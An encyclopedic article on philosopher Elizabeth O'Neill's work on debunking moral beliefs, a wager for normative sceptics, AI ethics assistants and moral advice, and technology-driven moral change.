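# Elizabeth O'Neill: philosopher of moral psychology, moral change and AI moral advice at TU Eindhoven

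## From Pittsburgh to Eindhoven: what the causes of moral beliefs show

Elizabeth O'Neill is a philosopher of moral psychology, moral knowledge and the ethics of technology, and an assistant professor in the Philosophy and Ethics group at Eindhoven University of Technology (TU/e) in the Netherlands. She studied history and biology as an undergraduate at Brown University, according to her TU/e profile, *Elizabeth O'Neill*, and then took a doctorate in History and Philosophy of Science at the University of Pittsburgh. Edouard Machery, a philosopher of cognitive science, supervised her dissertation and chaired her committee. She defended the dissertation on 5 May 2015. The University of Pittsburgh's *student career outcomes* list gives a tenure-track post at Eindhoven as her first job. Her public profiles give no start date, but an article she published in December 2015 already carries an Eindhoven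 address. In 2018–2019 she was a research fellow at Cornell Tech's Digital Life Initiative.

### Debunking a moral belief

O'Neill's first subject was moral epistemology, the study of whether and how people can know moral truths or justify their moral beliefs. She worked on debunking arguments, which hold that we should not trust a belief because the kind of cause that produced it does not track the truth. If psychologists could show that a juror found a defendant blameworthy because of the defendant's race, for example, the juror would lose her grounds for that belief and should suspend judgement, even though the defendant might be guilty. Kumar and May (2019) use racial bias in *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs* to make much the same point, that debunking a belief challenges its justification but leaves open whether it is true.

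The best-known arguments of this kind begin with evolution. In the 2000s Sharon Street and Richard Joyce argued that natural selection would have favoured whatever moral beliefs helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce, whether or not they were true. If so, it would take a lot of luck for those beliefs to match any independent moral facts, which casts doubt on all of morality at once. In the dissertation *The Epistemological Implications of the Causes of Moral Beliefs* (2015), O'Neill examined narrower groups of beliefs. O'Neill developed three new debunking arguments and reached negative conclusions about five kinds of belief: beliefs about harm that depend on sympathy, beliefs influenced by disgust, certain political beliefs, beliefs about punishment influenced by extraneous emotions, and beliefs about the fair distribution of resources.

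All five verdicts concern truth tracking, which O'Neill thinks is the epistemic property that should matter most in the moral domain. Roughly, a person tracks the truth of a claim if she would probably believe it if it were true and probably not believe it if it were false. O'Neill takes the idea from Sherrilyn Roush, who states it in conditional probabilities. The standard is externalist, meaning that it concerns how a belief is connected to the facts rather than how the believer could defend it. It suits the study of causes because finding out what triggered a judgement can reveal a lot about whether the judgement would have changed with the facts, but little about whether the person reasoned conscientiously. It also fits people's usual aim of getting moral questions right. O'Neill assumes that moral claims can be true or false, but not that moral facts exist independently of human minds.

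### Disgust, sympathy and fair shares

Others had already tried to debunk moral beliefs based on disgust. Daniel Kelly argued in a 2011 book that disgust evolved to protect people from disease by erring on the side of caution, so it raises many false alarms. But arguments of this kind tend to rely on a moral premise that an opponent can reject, such as that poisons and pathogens have no moral relevance. In *Which Causes of Moral Beliefs Matter?*, published in *Philosophy of Science*, O'Neill (2015) reaches Kelly's conclusion while assuming less.

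She starts from experiments in which people's level of disgust affected their moral judgements. She then argues that disgust is "sticky". Disgustingness passes easily from one thing to another and is hard to detach, even when people learn better. For example, people refuse juice stirred with a brand-new comb or a sterilised cockroach. Jonathan Haidt's work on "moral dumbfounding" suggests that the same holds in moral cases, since his subjects went on condemning supposedly harmless incest after they had run out of reasons. Her only premise about morality itself is that moral facts, if there are any, are fairly stable, and that badness does not spread between objects the way disgustingness does. She concludes that disgust is unlikely to track badness, and that we should have less confidence in moral beliefs it has substantially influenced. O'Neill gives the example of a person who feels disgust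 at an outgroup, comes to feel it at the group's traditions and symbols, whatever they are, and ends up judging them wrong.

O'Neill concedes in a footnote that the argument rules out the view that an action's wrongness consists in people's feeling disgust at it. The experimental evidence is also weaker than it once looked. Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin, whose 2015 review O'Neill lists among the objections, pooled the studies and found at most a small effect. But their review covers incidental disgust, such as disgust at a foul smell in the room where the subject is filling in a questionnaire. Disgust at the practice a person is judging, as in the outgroup example, may affect the judgment much more.

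She assesses sympathy differently, by finding a step on the way to the moral belief that we can check without settling any moral question. She grants for the sake of argument that if sympathy helps us reach moral truth, it does so by picking out beings in pain, and then looks at how well it does that. Sympathy sometimes misses pain. In a 2012 study by Sophie Trawalter and colleagues, white subjects tended to attribute less pain to black people. It also responds where there is no pain. People who watched videos of someone mistreating a robot showed physiological arousal and expressed empathy for the machine, and some soldiers have reportedly risked their lives to rescue robots. The robot evidence is weaker. People can feel for a machine without believing that it suffers, a distinction O'Neill herself treats as critical, and in one of the experiments she cites, the subjects voiced regret but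 destroyed the robots anyway. She concludes only that we should keep using sympathy to find pain, but rely less on beliefs that depend on it until we know in what settings it goes wrong.

In the dissertation, O'Neill holds that the psychological processes behind beliefs about fair distribution may look perfectly consistent with our tracking the truth, so examining them does not settle whether we do. She argues that the evolutionary origin of these beliefs is what leaves us without reason to think we track the truth. This is the only one of the five cases in which her conclusion depends on the remote cause.

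### Why start with the nearer causes

O'Neill calls the immediate psychological processes that produce a belief its proximal causes. Its distal causes are the earlier processes, chiefly evolution, that shaped that psychology. She was already emphasizing the distinction in a conference talk, *Biological causes and the epistemic status of moral beliefs* (O'Neill 2013), where she remarked that philosophers had paid far more attention to evolution than to emotions, unconscious rules or even the messiness of a room. The 2015 article bases a rule of method on this distinction: start with the proximal causes, and turn to evolution only if they leave the question open.

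The case for the rule rests on an asymmetry between proximal and distal causes. If we know from a psychological process's own features that it is reliable, learning how people came to have it adds nothing to our assessment of the beliefs it yields. But if we know only that evolution was unlikely to produce a reliable process, we could still learn more by examining the process it did produce, which might be reliable anyway. In probabilistic terms, the proximal cause screens off the distal one, but not vice versa.

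Her example comes from mathematics. Juana learned mathematical reasoning from a reputable textbook, and Marta learned it from a local mystic who mostly teaches falsehoods. Someone who knew only this would trust Juana and doubt Marta. But Marta happened to learn a reliable method, as anyone who examined her reasoning would see. The origins of a person's reasoning are useful evidence as long as we cannot examine the reasoning itself, though in Marta's case they mislead. O'Neill thinks evolution is similarly relevant when the evidence about a proximal process conflicts or we understand the process too poorly. She adds that it is also relevant to someone who wants to know about the beliefs of future generations, because evolution will continue to shape their psychology.

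A defender of evolutionary debunking can reply that disgust and sympathy influence only some moral beliefs, whereas evolution shaped them all. O'Neill answers that either kind of argument can be broad or narrow in scope. If all moral thinking shared some component and that component proved unreliable, an argument from proximal causes would apply to all moral beliefs. And if fairness norms and purity norms have separate evolutionary histories, an evolutionary argument can target only some moral beliefs.

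Regina Rini raised a harder objection in 2016, arguing that selective debunkers face a regress. To show that a process misses the moral truth, the debunker must rely on some moral judgements, which must be checked using further moral judgements, and so on without end. Yeo, in *Defusing the Regress Challenge to Debunking Arguments*, says that a critic could attack O'Neill's premise about disgust in this way. Many people think that money from a crime taints whoever knowingly takes it, so perhaps badness does spread by contact. One could answer that this taint depends on what the recipient knows, whereas a cockroach contaminates juice by touching it. On Yeo's reading, the sympathy argument seems to escape the regress, because whether an insect or a robot feels pain is not a moral question.

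O'Neill therefore overstates a little when she holds that we can judge disgust from its own properties alone. We also need an assumption about what moral facts are like. But this does not mean we should investigate evolution first. Yeo thinks that every debunking argument must make some contestable assumption about morality, and an evolutionary one has to assume that the beliefs selection favoured would differ from the true ones. It also has to get the biology right, and *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* gives several reasons to doubt the hypotheses on which Street and Joyce rely. Of the dissertation's arguments, the one about fair shares looks the most vulnerable.

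It is less clear how much the proximal arguments debunk. Kumar and May argue that anyone trying to debunk a large set of moral beliefs faces a dilemma. If an influence is a main basis of the beliefs, it tends to be respectable, and if it plainly distorts them, it tends to be minor. A minor distortion weakens a belief's justification without destroying it. In *Debunking Arguments in Moral Psychology*, Demaree-Cotton adds that an irrelevant influence on what people believe does not by itself debunk those beliefs, because whether it does depends on the mechanism. O'Neill supplies something like a mechanism in stickiness, and her advice in the article to reduce confidence fits a minor influence well enough. Her dissertation's unqualified conclusion that such beliefs do not track moral truth is harder to defend, except for beliefs that rest almost entirely on disgust.

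### Norms, innateness and the self

O'Neill's reply about scope assumes that different kinds of norms have different histories, and much of her other early work deals with similar questions. "Kinds of norms" (2017), a survey in *Philosophy Compass*, compares researchers' schemes for classifying norms. These include the distinction between moral and merely conventional rules, and moral foundations theory, Haidt's proposal that moral beliefs fall into a handful of domains such as harm and justice. "The normative sense", a handbook chapter written with Machery (dated 2018 in the online directory PhilPeople and 2019 in other bibliographies), examines what varies across cultures and what does not, including which parts of life people have norms about. She and Machery had earlier edited *Current Controversies in Experimental Philosophy* (2014), in which twelve philosophers debate four topics from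 a field that applies experimental evidence to philosophical questions.

In a 2015 article in *Biology and Philosophy*, O'Neill defends the concept of innateness against those who would drop it. On her account, calling a trait innate means claiming that its appearance is insensitive to specified variations in the environment. A trait can then be innate relative to one range of environments but not another, so asking whether it is innate is incomplete without specifying the range.

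O'Neill's two papers with Sven Nyholm in the *Cambridge Quarterly of Healthcare Ethics* are less closely related to the causes of moral beliefs. They concern deep brain stimulation, a treatment that sends current through electrodes in the patient's brain. Ethicists had mostly asked whether it threatens the patient's continuity over time. In 2016, O'Neill and Nyholm found that question too narrow and brought in the notion of a true self. In their 2017 reply to Jonathan Pugh, Hannah Maslen and Julian Savulescu, they agreed that the notion has both an essentialist side, on which a person discovers who she is, and an existentialist side, on which she makes herself through her choices.

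### A wager for the sceptic

Selective debunking leaves most of a person's values intact, but a debunking argument against all normative beliefs at once might leave a person with none. In *A Normativity Wager for Skeptics*, published in the journal *Topoi*, O'Neill (2023) considers what such a person would do next. The article was funded by the Dutch research programme Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies and by her Veni grant for work on artificial ethicists, which are imagined AI systems that reason about morality.

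Her sceptic is "Pyrrhonian", after the ancient school that suspended judgement. This sceptic has no view on whether there are reasons to act, or on what they would require. She keeps one conviction, that if there are reasons, some of them are irreducibly normative and categorical, meaning that they bind her whatever her attitudes.

Guy Kahane had offered a wager against the nihilist in 2017, on the model of Pascal's wager for belief in God. If nothing matters, believing that something does costs nothing; if something matters, the belief keeps people acting on their values, which may be roughly right. Martin Peterson replied with a version of the old "many gods" objection to Pascal. Perhaps what matters is so unlike our values that acting on them makes things worse. O'Neill thinks this defeats the wager for her sceptic, who has no opinion about which values would be the right ones. She therefore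 changes the bet, from what to believe to what to attempt:

| | There is at least one reason that applies to me | No reasons apply to me |
|---|---|---|
| I attempt to comply with any reasons there may be | Possible value | Neither good nor bad |
| I do not attempt it | No value | Neither good nor bad |

The many-gods objection would return if, in some possible world, it were better not to try to comply with reasons. O'Neill imagines a demon who arranges for the world to go better if the agent doesn't try. The agent could not decide against trying for that reason, because in deciding for a reason she would already be trying to comply with one. So although the demon can make the world worse, he cannot give her a reason that she could follow by not trying.

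Attempting is thus the only option that could have any value, a property O'Neill calls sole possible value. She also claims that attempting "superdominates", a stronger version of the usual requirement that an option be never worse and sometimes better. This claim is less secure, because superdominance requires the worst result of not attempting to be worse than the worst result of attempting. If not attempting merely has no value, that is true only if we ignore the right-hand column, which we don't have to do to establish sole possible value.

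O'Neill predicts that a sceptic who thinks the problem through will find herself motivated to make the attempt, much as a foraging bird heads for the only spot that might hold food. This is a psychological prediction, and she does not offer the wager as proof that there are reasons, nor does it prove that. The evidence so far is introspective. O'Neill reports that the wager works on her, and invites readers to put themselves in the sceptic's position and see whether it works on them. The sceptic may remain a sceptic throughout, or she may stop being one, either because it comes to seem to her that she has a reason or because she sets about acquiring the belief in the expectation that it will help her comply. There would be a rational way out of scepticism if the decision principles behind the wager were conceptual truths, but O'Neill is unsure that they are. The wager also does not establish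 what anyone should do. At most it gives the sceptic a motive to find out what her reasons would be if she had any, and to stay alive long enough to act on them.

The wager depends heavily on the right-hand column, which covers the case where realism is false. Joe Carlsmith, in an essay against wagering on normative realism, objects that such bets give horrible advice when an act brings modest benefits if realism is true and terrible harm if it is false. This objection has no force for O'Neill's sceptic, because she already accepts that without irreducibly normative reasons there are no reasons at all, so harm in that column counts for nothing. Someone who thinks suffering would matter either way will count that harm, which makes the wager much less one-sided.

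## Whether to trust an AI's moral advice: the work of 2018 to 2022

O'Neill won a Veni grant in the 2018 call, a Dutch award of 250,000 euros for recent doctoral graduates. The Netherlands Organisation for Scientific Research funded 154 of the 1,115 proposals in that round, according to TU/e. Her project on artificial ethicists ran from February 2019 to December 2022. She imagines an AI that has learned moral concepts from vast records of how people act, judge and theorise, and that may reason about morality better than they do.

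A person might ask such a system whether to become a pacifist, or how to balance courage and caution. The system could base its answer on the person's own values or on those it concludes the person should have. In the project description, TU/e's *The Artificial Ethicists [Veni]*, O'Neill expects that the person and the system would sometimes disagree about the person's most fundamental values, and that probably no human could understand all the system's arguments. She asks under what conditions, if any, the person should defer to the system, meaning accept a moral judgement because the system made it.

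O'Neill planned first to work out what features an artificial ethicist would probably have and how it would differ from a human adviser. Next she would look for ways to evaluate the reliability of its judgements, much as her dissertation had evaluated the processes behind human moral beliefs. Finally she would ask whether people could have epistemic or moral reasons not to defer to a system even when they had good reason to think it more reliable than themselves.

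In the TU/e interview *Evaluating whether AI systems are ethical*, O'Neill explains that she treats artificial general intelligence as a thought experiment. She means an AI that can act on its own in many settings and modify itself to pursue its goals. We would not fully understand such a system and would sometimes disagree with it, so thinking about it should point us to general strategies for judging moral advice. She wants to apply those strategies to the much simpler systems that already influence who gets a job, parole or government benefits. She thinks many of these were adopted without adequate evaluation or enough attention to which decisions people should hand over.

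The strategies might not carry over. One can check a parole algorithm's predictions against who reoffends, but there is no comparable record of who was right to become a pacifist. Moral advice is more comparable to the moral choices that go into such an algorithm, which reoffending statistics cannot settle either. O'Neill points out that computer scientists have defined fairness in dozens of ways, and someone has to decide which definition suits a given decision.

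### Klincewicz, Frank and Kemmer

O'Neill turned to a more modest kind of system next. In *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants*, O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer (2022) ask whether AI could help people who want to reason better about morality. The chapter appeared online in *The Oxford Handbook of Digital Ethics* on 20 October 2022, about six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The printed handbook followed in 2024, so one library catalogue lists the chapter as Kemmer, Klincewicz and O'Neill (2024).

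Michał Klincewicz had been publishing on the subject since 2016, when he was at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement* (2016), he criticises a design by Julian Savulescu and Hannah Maslen. The user would assign a weight between 0 and 1 to each value on a list that includes legality, fairness and protecting the environment. The system would score each possible action from 1 to −1 on how far it upholds or compromises each value, adjust the scores by the user's weights, and suggest the best action.

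Klincewicz objects that such advice depends on the user's existing values. He imagines John, a racist who sees a police officer verbally abusing a Chinese person. John sincerely gives justice and benevolence the maximum weight. He receives the system's advice that these values require him to report the officer, but ignores it because he thinks Chinese people do not count.

Klincewicz prefers a system that argues with John, starting from uncontroversial premises and drawing on theories such as Kant's or utilitarianism. John would probably still resist, but he would have to face the conflict between his racism and those theories. Klincewicz also hopes to exploit people's trust in automated systems, which he admits is sometimes undue, because John may listen to a machine when he would not listen to a person. He answers the charge of paternalism by saying that the system persuades John without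 coercing him, so the decision remains John's.

The two parts of this proposal are in tension. The reply to the charge of paternalism is good if John changes his mind because he sees the force of the argument. But if he changes it because he trusts computers more than he should, the machine has bypassed his judgement. He is then close to being someone who follows a machine's moral advice without adequate reasons, which Klincewicz and his co-authors treated as a problem six years later.

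Klincewicz also wrote about the foundations of such systems with Lily Frank, a philosopher at Eindhoven. *Metaethics in Context of Engineering Ethical and Moral Systems* (Frank and Klincewicz, 2016) argues that what an engineer can hope to achieve depends on metaethics, the study of what moral judgements are and whether anything makes them true. If there are moral facts independent of us, an AI might detect moral features of the world that we miss, as a microscope detects things too small for us to see. If there are none, it can only simulate how people form moral judgements, as a forecasting model simulates the weather. Even an AI that could detect moral facts would be hard to trust, because we could check its answers only against our other moral beliefs.

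In a second paper, *Making Metaethics Work for AI* (2018), Klincewicz and Frank conclude that an adviser built on the assumption that there are moral facts is riskier, but that without this assumption there is less reason to build one. Another joint work, *Uses and Abuses of AI Ethics*, lists deciding how much to speculate about the future among the field's challenges. It is fair to ask how much speculation is appropriate about artificial ethicists too.

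By 2019 Klincewicz also had a post at Tilburg University, and his interest had moved from arguments to habits. In *Robotic Nudges for Moral Improvement through Stoic Practice* (2019), he proposes robots that prompt people to do Stoic exercises, such as reviewing the day or sorting what they can control from what they cannot. The exercises are meant to train capacities such as taking another person's point of view, so that users come to care about more people. The designer therefore largely avoids having to decide which moral beliefs are right. Klincewicz concedes that the evidence is indirect. Cognitive behavioural therapy has Stoic roots and works for conditions such as anxiety and depression, but that is weak evidence that the exercises make people treat others better.

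The chapter gives no affiliation for Michiel Kemmer, and public sources do not show what post Kemmer held at the time or how the three authors came to work together. Klincewicz had several links to O'Neill's department. Frank was O'Neill's colleague there, and Klincewicz presented an early version of the Stoic paper at an Eindhoven seminar organised by Sven Nyholm, O'Neill's co-author on deep brain stimulation.

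In the chapter's acknowledgements, O'Neill and colleagues thank audiences at a Cornell Tech seminar, at an Eindhoven research meeting on artificial moral agents and at CEPE 2019, a computer ethics conference, so earlier versions existed about three years before publication. A Cornell Tech fellowship, the Veni grant and a visit to the Simons Institute at Berkeley supported O'Neill's part of the work. The fellowship came under a US National Science Foundation grant led by Helen Nissenbaum, whose account of privacy, contextual integrity, O'Neill later extended.

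### Flora's lunch

The chapter begins with Flora in a restaurant. Her friends have been discussing climate change and animal welfare, and when the waiter arrives she no longer knows whether to order the local roast beef, the chicken, the salmon or the vegan quinoa. She wonders whether fish feel pain and which dish took the most resources to produce. She has also begun to doubt her assumption that ecosystems matter only because they are useful.

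O'Neill and colleagues think people with almost any values can see three ways they might do better. They may fail to live up to their own judgements, as Flora would if she decided to be a vegetarian and then ordered the beef. They may misapply their values, perhaps because they have the facts wrong. Flora might wrongly believe that local beef has a smaller carbon footprint than imported salmon. She might also feel more sympathy for cows than for chickens and regard that as a bias. Or their basic values may be mistaken. Flora might come to think she had always given animals too little weight. The chapter is mainly about misapplied values.

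An artificial ethics assistant is an AI system that people design and use to improve human moral reasoning. The most feasible version in 2022 was a recommender system, like those of Spotify or Amazon, that took moral preferences into account. Some apps already gave information about restaurants or clothing companies, and some automated investment advisers could avoid weapons or tobacco, but none adapted to a user's values in detail. To do that, an assistant would have to learn those values, perhaps by giving the user surveys, watching what she chooses, comparing her with other people or asking for feedback on its recommendations.

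The assistant could help Flora before she sits down to eat, by training her to recognise what others are feeling or by finding patterns in her past judgements and showing her which principles she seems to hold. It could also help while she is deciding. It might screen the menu for meat, offer arguments for vegetarianism that start from her own values, or warn her that she is short of sleep and might decide better later. If her grandmother has lovingly grilled a chicken for her, it might remind her that she has regretted ignoring the cook's feelings before.

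This kind of help aims at individual value alignment, which means bringing a person's judgements and decisions closer to her own core values. This differs from moral improvement, which means making those judgements and decisions better, whatever her values are. The two may coincide if her values are roughly right, but an assistant that made John more consistent in his racism would achieve alignment and make him a worse person. O'Neill and colleagues ask only whether an assistant could achieve alignment, which leaves out the central case of the Veni project, an AI that tells people to change their basic values. They find three serious problems even with this narrower aim.

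### Moral data

To give Flora personal advice, an assistant would need moral data about her, such as what she values, how she judges controversial cases, and perhaps patterns in her moral psychology that she has never noticed. O'Neill and colleagues point out that many other people would want this data. A landlord might want to know whether a tenant respects property, a parent might want to know whether a babysitter would be a bad influence, and a government might want to identify its dissidents. People also tolerate moral disagreement less than other kinds, so the data could end friendships or lead employers to impose tests of moral purity. Until now, people have learned about one another's values piecemeal, from behaviour, rumour and what others choose to disclose.

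The risk extends to people who never use an assistant. If the records showed that people with certain traits tend to hold certain moral views, others could draw conclusions about anyone with those traits and discriminate against them.

Defenders can answer that an assistant does not need so much information about its user. Savulescu and Maslen suggest a list of nine values, so a user's profile might start out as nine numbers. In 2020, Lara and Deckers proposed a "Socratic assistant" that would examine a user's beliefs in conversation, and it could in principle delete the conversation afterwards. Engineers might also use federated learning, which trains a shared model while leaving each person's data on their own device.

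These measures reduce the risk, but they make the help less personal or leave some of the danger in place. Nine numbers are too few to help Flora much at her lunch, yet they are still revealing, since a landlord would want to know that an applicant had given legality a weight of 0.1. A Socratic assistant that forgot everything could not remind Flora of what she had regretted at her grandmother's. Federated learning would not stop anyone from using the finished model to guess the views of non-users. The objection is therefore strong against highly personalised assistants, which O'Neill and colleagues urge caution about, and much weaker against a general assistant that knows little about its user.

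### Outside influence on the system

Even an assistant that starts from Flora's values depends on many decisions by other people. Designers choose which options it presents and in what order, and order alone can affect how people reason. A company or a political group may want to steer her. The assistant could also change her core values without anyone intending it, or keep her from outgrowing the values she has now. Flora can reject the advice or stop using the assistant at any time, but O'Neill and colleagues doubt she could ever adequately confirm that it serves her values.

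Giubilini and Savulescu (2018), in *The artificial moral advisor*, are more hopeful. They model their adviser on Roderick Firth's ideal observer, an imaginary judge who is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. Unlike Firth's observer, their adviser would take the user's own principles into account. They argue that it would respect and even enhance her autonomy by helping her bring her principles and her judgements about cases into balance without the distortions of prejudice. But their argument describes an adviser that works as intended, while O'Neill and her co-authors ask how a user could tell whether her adviser does.

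A defender might do better to compare the assistant with the influences Flora is already under. Her friends have just unsettled her views over lunch, the restaurant chose the menu, and she could not fully reconstruct those influences either. So outside influence alone is no reason to refuse an assistant. But Flora's friends disagree with one another in front of her, whereas a single company's design choices could push many users in the same direction without their noticing.

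Flora could also check the assistant to some extent by thinking carefully about a number of cases by herself and seeing whether it agrees. Frank and Klincewicz saw it as a problem that we could compare the moral microscope's answers only with our own moral beliefs. For value alignment this is the right comparison, because the user's own values are the standard. Flora should write down her verdicts before she starts using the assistant, because the test would be worthless if the assistant had already altered her values. The test would catch a crude bias, though probably not a subtle one.

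### Advice without adequate reasons

Suppose that, given Flora's values, she should eat her grandmother's chicken. She eats it only because the assistant recommends it, without seeing that this would show respect for her grandmother's efforts. O'Neill and colleagues draw on a 2001 argument by Nickel that acting morally requires understanding the moral claim one acts on, including the reasons for it. If he is right, Flora has done the right thing but may not have acted morally. She will also be no better at deciding what to do at the next such meal.

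Deferring to another person can be acceptable, for instance when little is at stake or when the adviser shares our values and knows better how to apply them. But this may be partly because we can hold people responsible for their advice, and it is doubtful that we can do the same with an AI.

This bears directly on the last step of the Veni project, since it would be a reason not to defer even if the advice were always correct. How much it should count depends on the decision. If Flora wants to spare animals from suffering, actually sparing them matters more than understanding the case for it. Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu (2022), in *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making*, likewise hold that what makes a decision good varies by domain. Accuracy is what matters in diagnosing cancer from a scan, but it is only one of two goals in clinical ethics. There is also an older dispute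 about whether anyone is a moral expert. Rodríguez-López and Rueda (2023), in *Artificial moral experts*, observe that people readily accept experts in most fields but hesitate to accept moral experts, whether human or artificial.

Lara and Deckers's proposal largely avoids the problem. Their assistant would talk with the user and test her beliefs for factual, logical and ethical faults, with the aim of eventually teaching her to reason this way without it. Lara argued in 2021 that a virtual assistant might do this better than a human. O'Neill and colleagues accept that a user who acquired her own reasons this way would no longer be relying on the assistant's word, so their objection applies mainly to assistants that issue recommendations. In *Rage against the authority machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) similarly argue that artificial advisers should inspire people to act morally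 instead of merely telling them how to act.

O'Neill and her co-authors doubt that an assistant could also give reasons for its recommendations, because machine-learning systems are so complex that people struggle to work out what produced a given output. But an explanation of what caused the advice is different from a reason to follow it. The explanation would help Flora decide how far to trust the system. A reason to follow the advice might be that her grandmother would feel hurt by a refusal, and Flora can see why that matters even if it played no part in the system's calculations.

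An opaque system could therefore give her good reasons but select them to favour the conclusion its maker prefers. Klincewicz had already noted in 2016 that a speaker can manipulate people with relevant facts by deliberately leaving others out.

Some risks would remain no matter how good the reasons were. O'Neill and colleagues use an example from Giubilini and Savulescu, in which a strict utilitarian's assistant recommends giving half her income to charity and she starts to think that utilitarianism is too demanding. We may be able to keep our standards high only because we are free to fall short of them. People who leave moral reasoning to software might also lose the ability to do it themselves, or stop discussing moral questions with others. Frank (2019), in *What Do We Have to Lose?*, considers a related worry about technologies that spare people moral struggle. Flora may also have a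 duty to think of her grandmother's feelings without a reminder.

Help given in advance, such as training, is less likely to make users dependent, because they keep the skills they have learned. If an assistant takes over part of the reasoning, O'Neill and colleagues want good evidence before its release that it does not weaken people's ability to reason unaided. People have since increasingly used language models as moral advisers, but Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar warn in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing tests may not adequately assess the models' moral reasoning.

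## Technology and moral change: her work in the ESDiT programme

O'Neill studied how technologies adopted by millions of people can change the morality of a whole society, a larger change than an ethics assistant might make to one user's values. She did this work with colleagues in Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies (ESDiT), a Dutch research programme that runs from January 2020 to December 2029. Philip Brey of Twente leads the programme in partnership with Delft, Utrecht and Eindhoven, and researchers from Wageningen, Leiden and University Medical Center Utrecht also take part. The Dutch education ministry's Gravitation scheme awarded it 17.9 million euros in 2019, the scheme's first grant to a project in philosophy, according to the University of Twente's *Gravitation grant for innovative outlook on the social and ethical challenges*. Matching funds from the participating institutions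 bring the budget to 27 million euros, according to the University of Illinois, one of whose professors advises the programme.

The founders think new technologies have unsettled the concepts ethicists use to judge them, such as autonomy, justice and responsibility, so ethicists must revise those concepts first. In *Conceptual Disruption and the Ethics of Technology*, Hopster, Brey and colleagues (2023) give the example of a baby removed from an artificial womb after forty weeks. "Giving birth" does not quite describe this, because a birth involves two living beings and here there is only one. Hopster and colleagues distinguish such conceptual disruption from social disruption, in which an important part of social life can no longer go on as before, and cite O'Neill's work on social disruption.

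The Munich ethics centre ZEPP, where O'Neill has also been a fellow, describes her as a research fellow in the ESDiT consortium. She was not among the six main applicants for the grant, and her public profiles do not include the date she joined the consortium.

### What makes a moral change a revolution

In *Recent Work on Moral Revolutions* (2022), Klenk, O'Neill and colleagues review about twenty years of philosophical writing. Nearly all the philosophers they survey think that a moral revolution happens to a group and changes something fundamental. Several add that behaviour must change as well as attitudes. But they mean different things by "fundamental". For Robert Baker, what was once commendable or acceptable becomes deplorable, or the reverse. For Allen Buchanan, the change concerns which beings have moral standing.

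Many of these philosophers borrow from Thomas Kuhn, who argued that scientists on either side of a scientific revolution lack a common measure for comparing their theories. In Kwame Anthony Appiah's fairly mild moral version, people look back at an abandoned practice and wonder what they were thinking. In Baker's version, the two sides justify their views by different criteria. Klenk and colleagues point out that either can happen without the other. For instance, a person can find foot-binding baffling without needing any new concept to condemn it.

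Philosophers also disagree about how fast a moral revolution must be and whether it must be intended. Appiah thinks of a revolution as a large change in a short time, whereas Baker allows that generations may pass between the new idea and the new behaviour. Baker also requires that dissidents set out to change the community's morality. He calls a transformation that nobody campaigned for "drift". Cecilie Eriksen, one of O'Neill's co-authors, thinks some unintended changes should also be called revolutions.

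### How pistols may have helped to end duelling

The second joint paper, *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs* (Hopster, Arora and colleagues, 2022), examines what technology contributes to such changes. O'Neill is one of its nine authors. It appeared online in July 2022 and in a journal issue in 2025. The paper defines a technomoral revolution as a radical change in a group's morally significant practices in which technology plays a noteworthy role. Its four cases are duelling, the contraceptive pill, substitutes for meat, and the plough.

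Aristocratic men in early modern Europe fought duels to defend their honour against insults or accusations. By the middle of the nineteenth century the custom had died out in Britain. Appiah's explanation is that duelling lost its connection with honour, partly because businessmen and tradesmen had taken it up. Hopster and colleagues think he overlooked another cause, the switch from swords to pistols. For most of the sixteenth to eighteenth centuries duellists used swords, which aristocrats owned and had learned to handle in their youth, and a small difference in skill could decide the fight. The pistols that replaced them during the eighteenth century required less practice and were easier for men outside the aristocracy to obtain. As more of these men duelled, fighting a duel became weaker evidence that a man was a gentleman. Eventually people came to see the practice as vulgar or comical,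 partly because of cartoons in the popular press.

The risk of death in duels went down with the use of pistols, so pistols did not end duelling by making it deadlier. Early pistols were so inaccurate that duellists often missed, and as accuracy improved, new norms discouraged sights and rifling and required duellists to stand further apart. Few gentlemen carried pistols, so someone usually had to fetch them, which gave the duellists time to calm down and their friends time to intervene.

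The argument depends on disputed history. Shoemaker, the historian who supplies most of these details, denies that the middle class brought duelling into disrepute. In London records from 1660–1724 and 1775–1800, he found that the vast majority of duellists were gentlemen, although the share of non-gentlemen rose. He attributes the decline to a gentler ideal of the gentleman and to alternatives such as lawsuits and newspaper statements. Hopster and colleagues acknowledge the disagreement. Shoemaker's figures stop about fifty years before duelling ended in Britain, so they do not refute the pistol hypothesis, but the paper has no later figures to support it.

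Whether these cases count as revolutions depends on the criteria in the earlier survey. Nobody introduced pistols to abolish duelling, so Baker would presumably classify the end of duelling as drift. The pill fits his account better, because the birth-control campaigner Margaret Sanger's organisation and the philanthropist Katherine McCormick helped fund the research behind it. The meat case still lacks the necessary change in behaviour. In a 2015 American poll, nearly a third of respondents wanted animals to have the same rights as people, yet meat production in Europe and North America has risen steadily since the 1960s. Hopster and colleagues regard this revolution as still in the making, and suggest that meat grown without animals could advance it by letting people act on their concern for animals without giving up the taste of meat.

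They chose cases in which technology seemed to matter, so the paper cannot show how often it does. They also decline to judge whether the changes were for the better.

### From privacy to everything people care about

O'Neill proposes a way of making that judgement in *Contextual Integrity as a General Conceptual Tool for Evaluating Technological Change* (2022). She adapts an idea from Helen Nissenbaum, who led the grant behind O'Neill's Cornell Tech fellowship. Nissenbaum holds that information should flow according to the norms of the context it comes from. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, she explains that such a norm specifies the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and the conditions for sharing it. A doctor may send a patient's test results to a specialist in confidence but may not show them to a stranger. The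 account also explains why one company recording the contents of someone's trolley on ten occasions differs from ten shoppers each glancing into it once. Nissenbaum presumes that something is wrong if a new technology breaks an entrenched norm, but the technology can still be acceptable if it serves the purposes of the context, such as curing illness in health care.

O'Neill extends this from norms about information to all the norms a technology may disturb, and from privacy to the full range of human concerns. She defines a context as having integrity to the extent that its characteristic practices and norms advance the shared ends of the people in it. She uses "ends" as a technical term for all of a person's evaluative attitudes, including moral principles and ordinary wishes.

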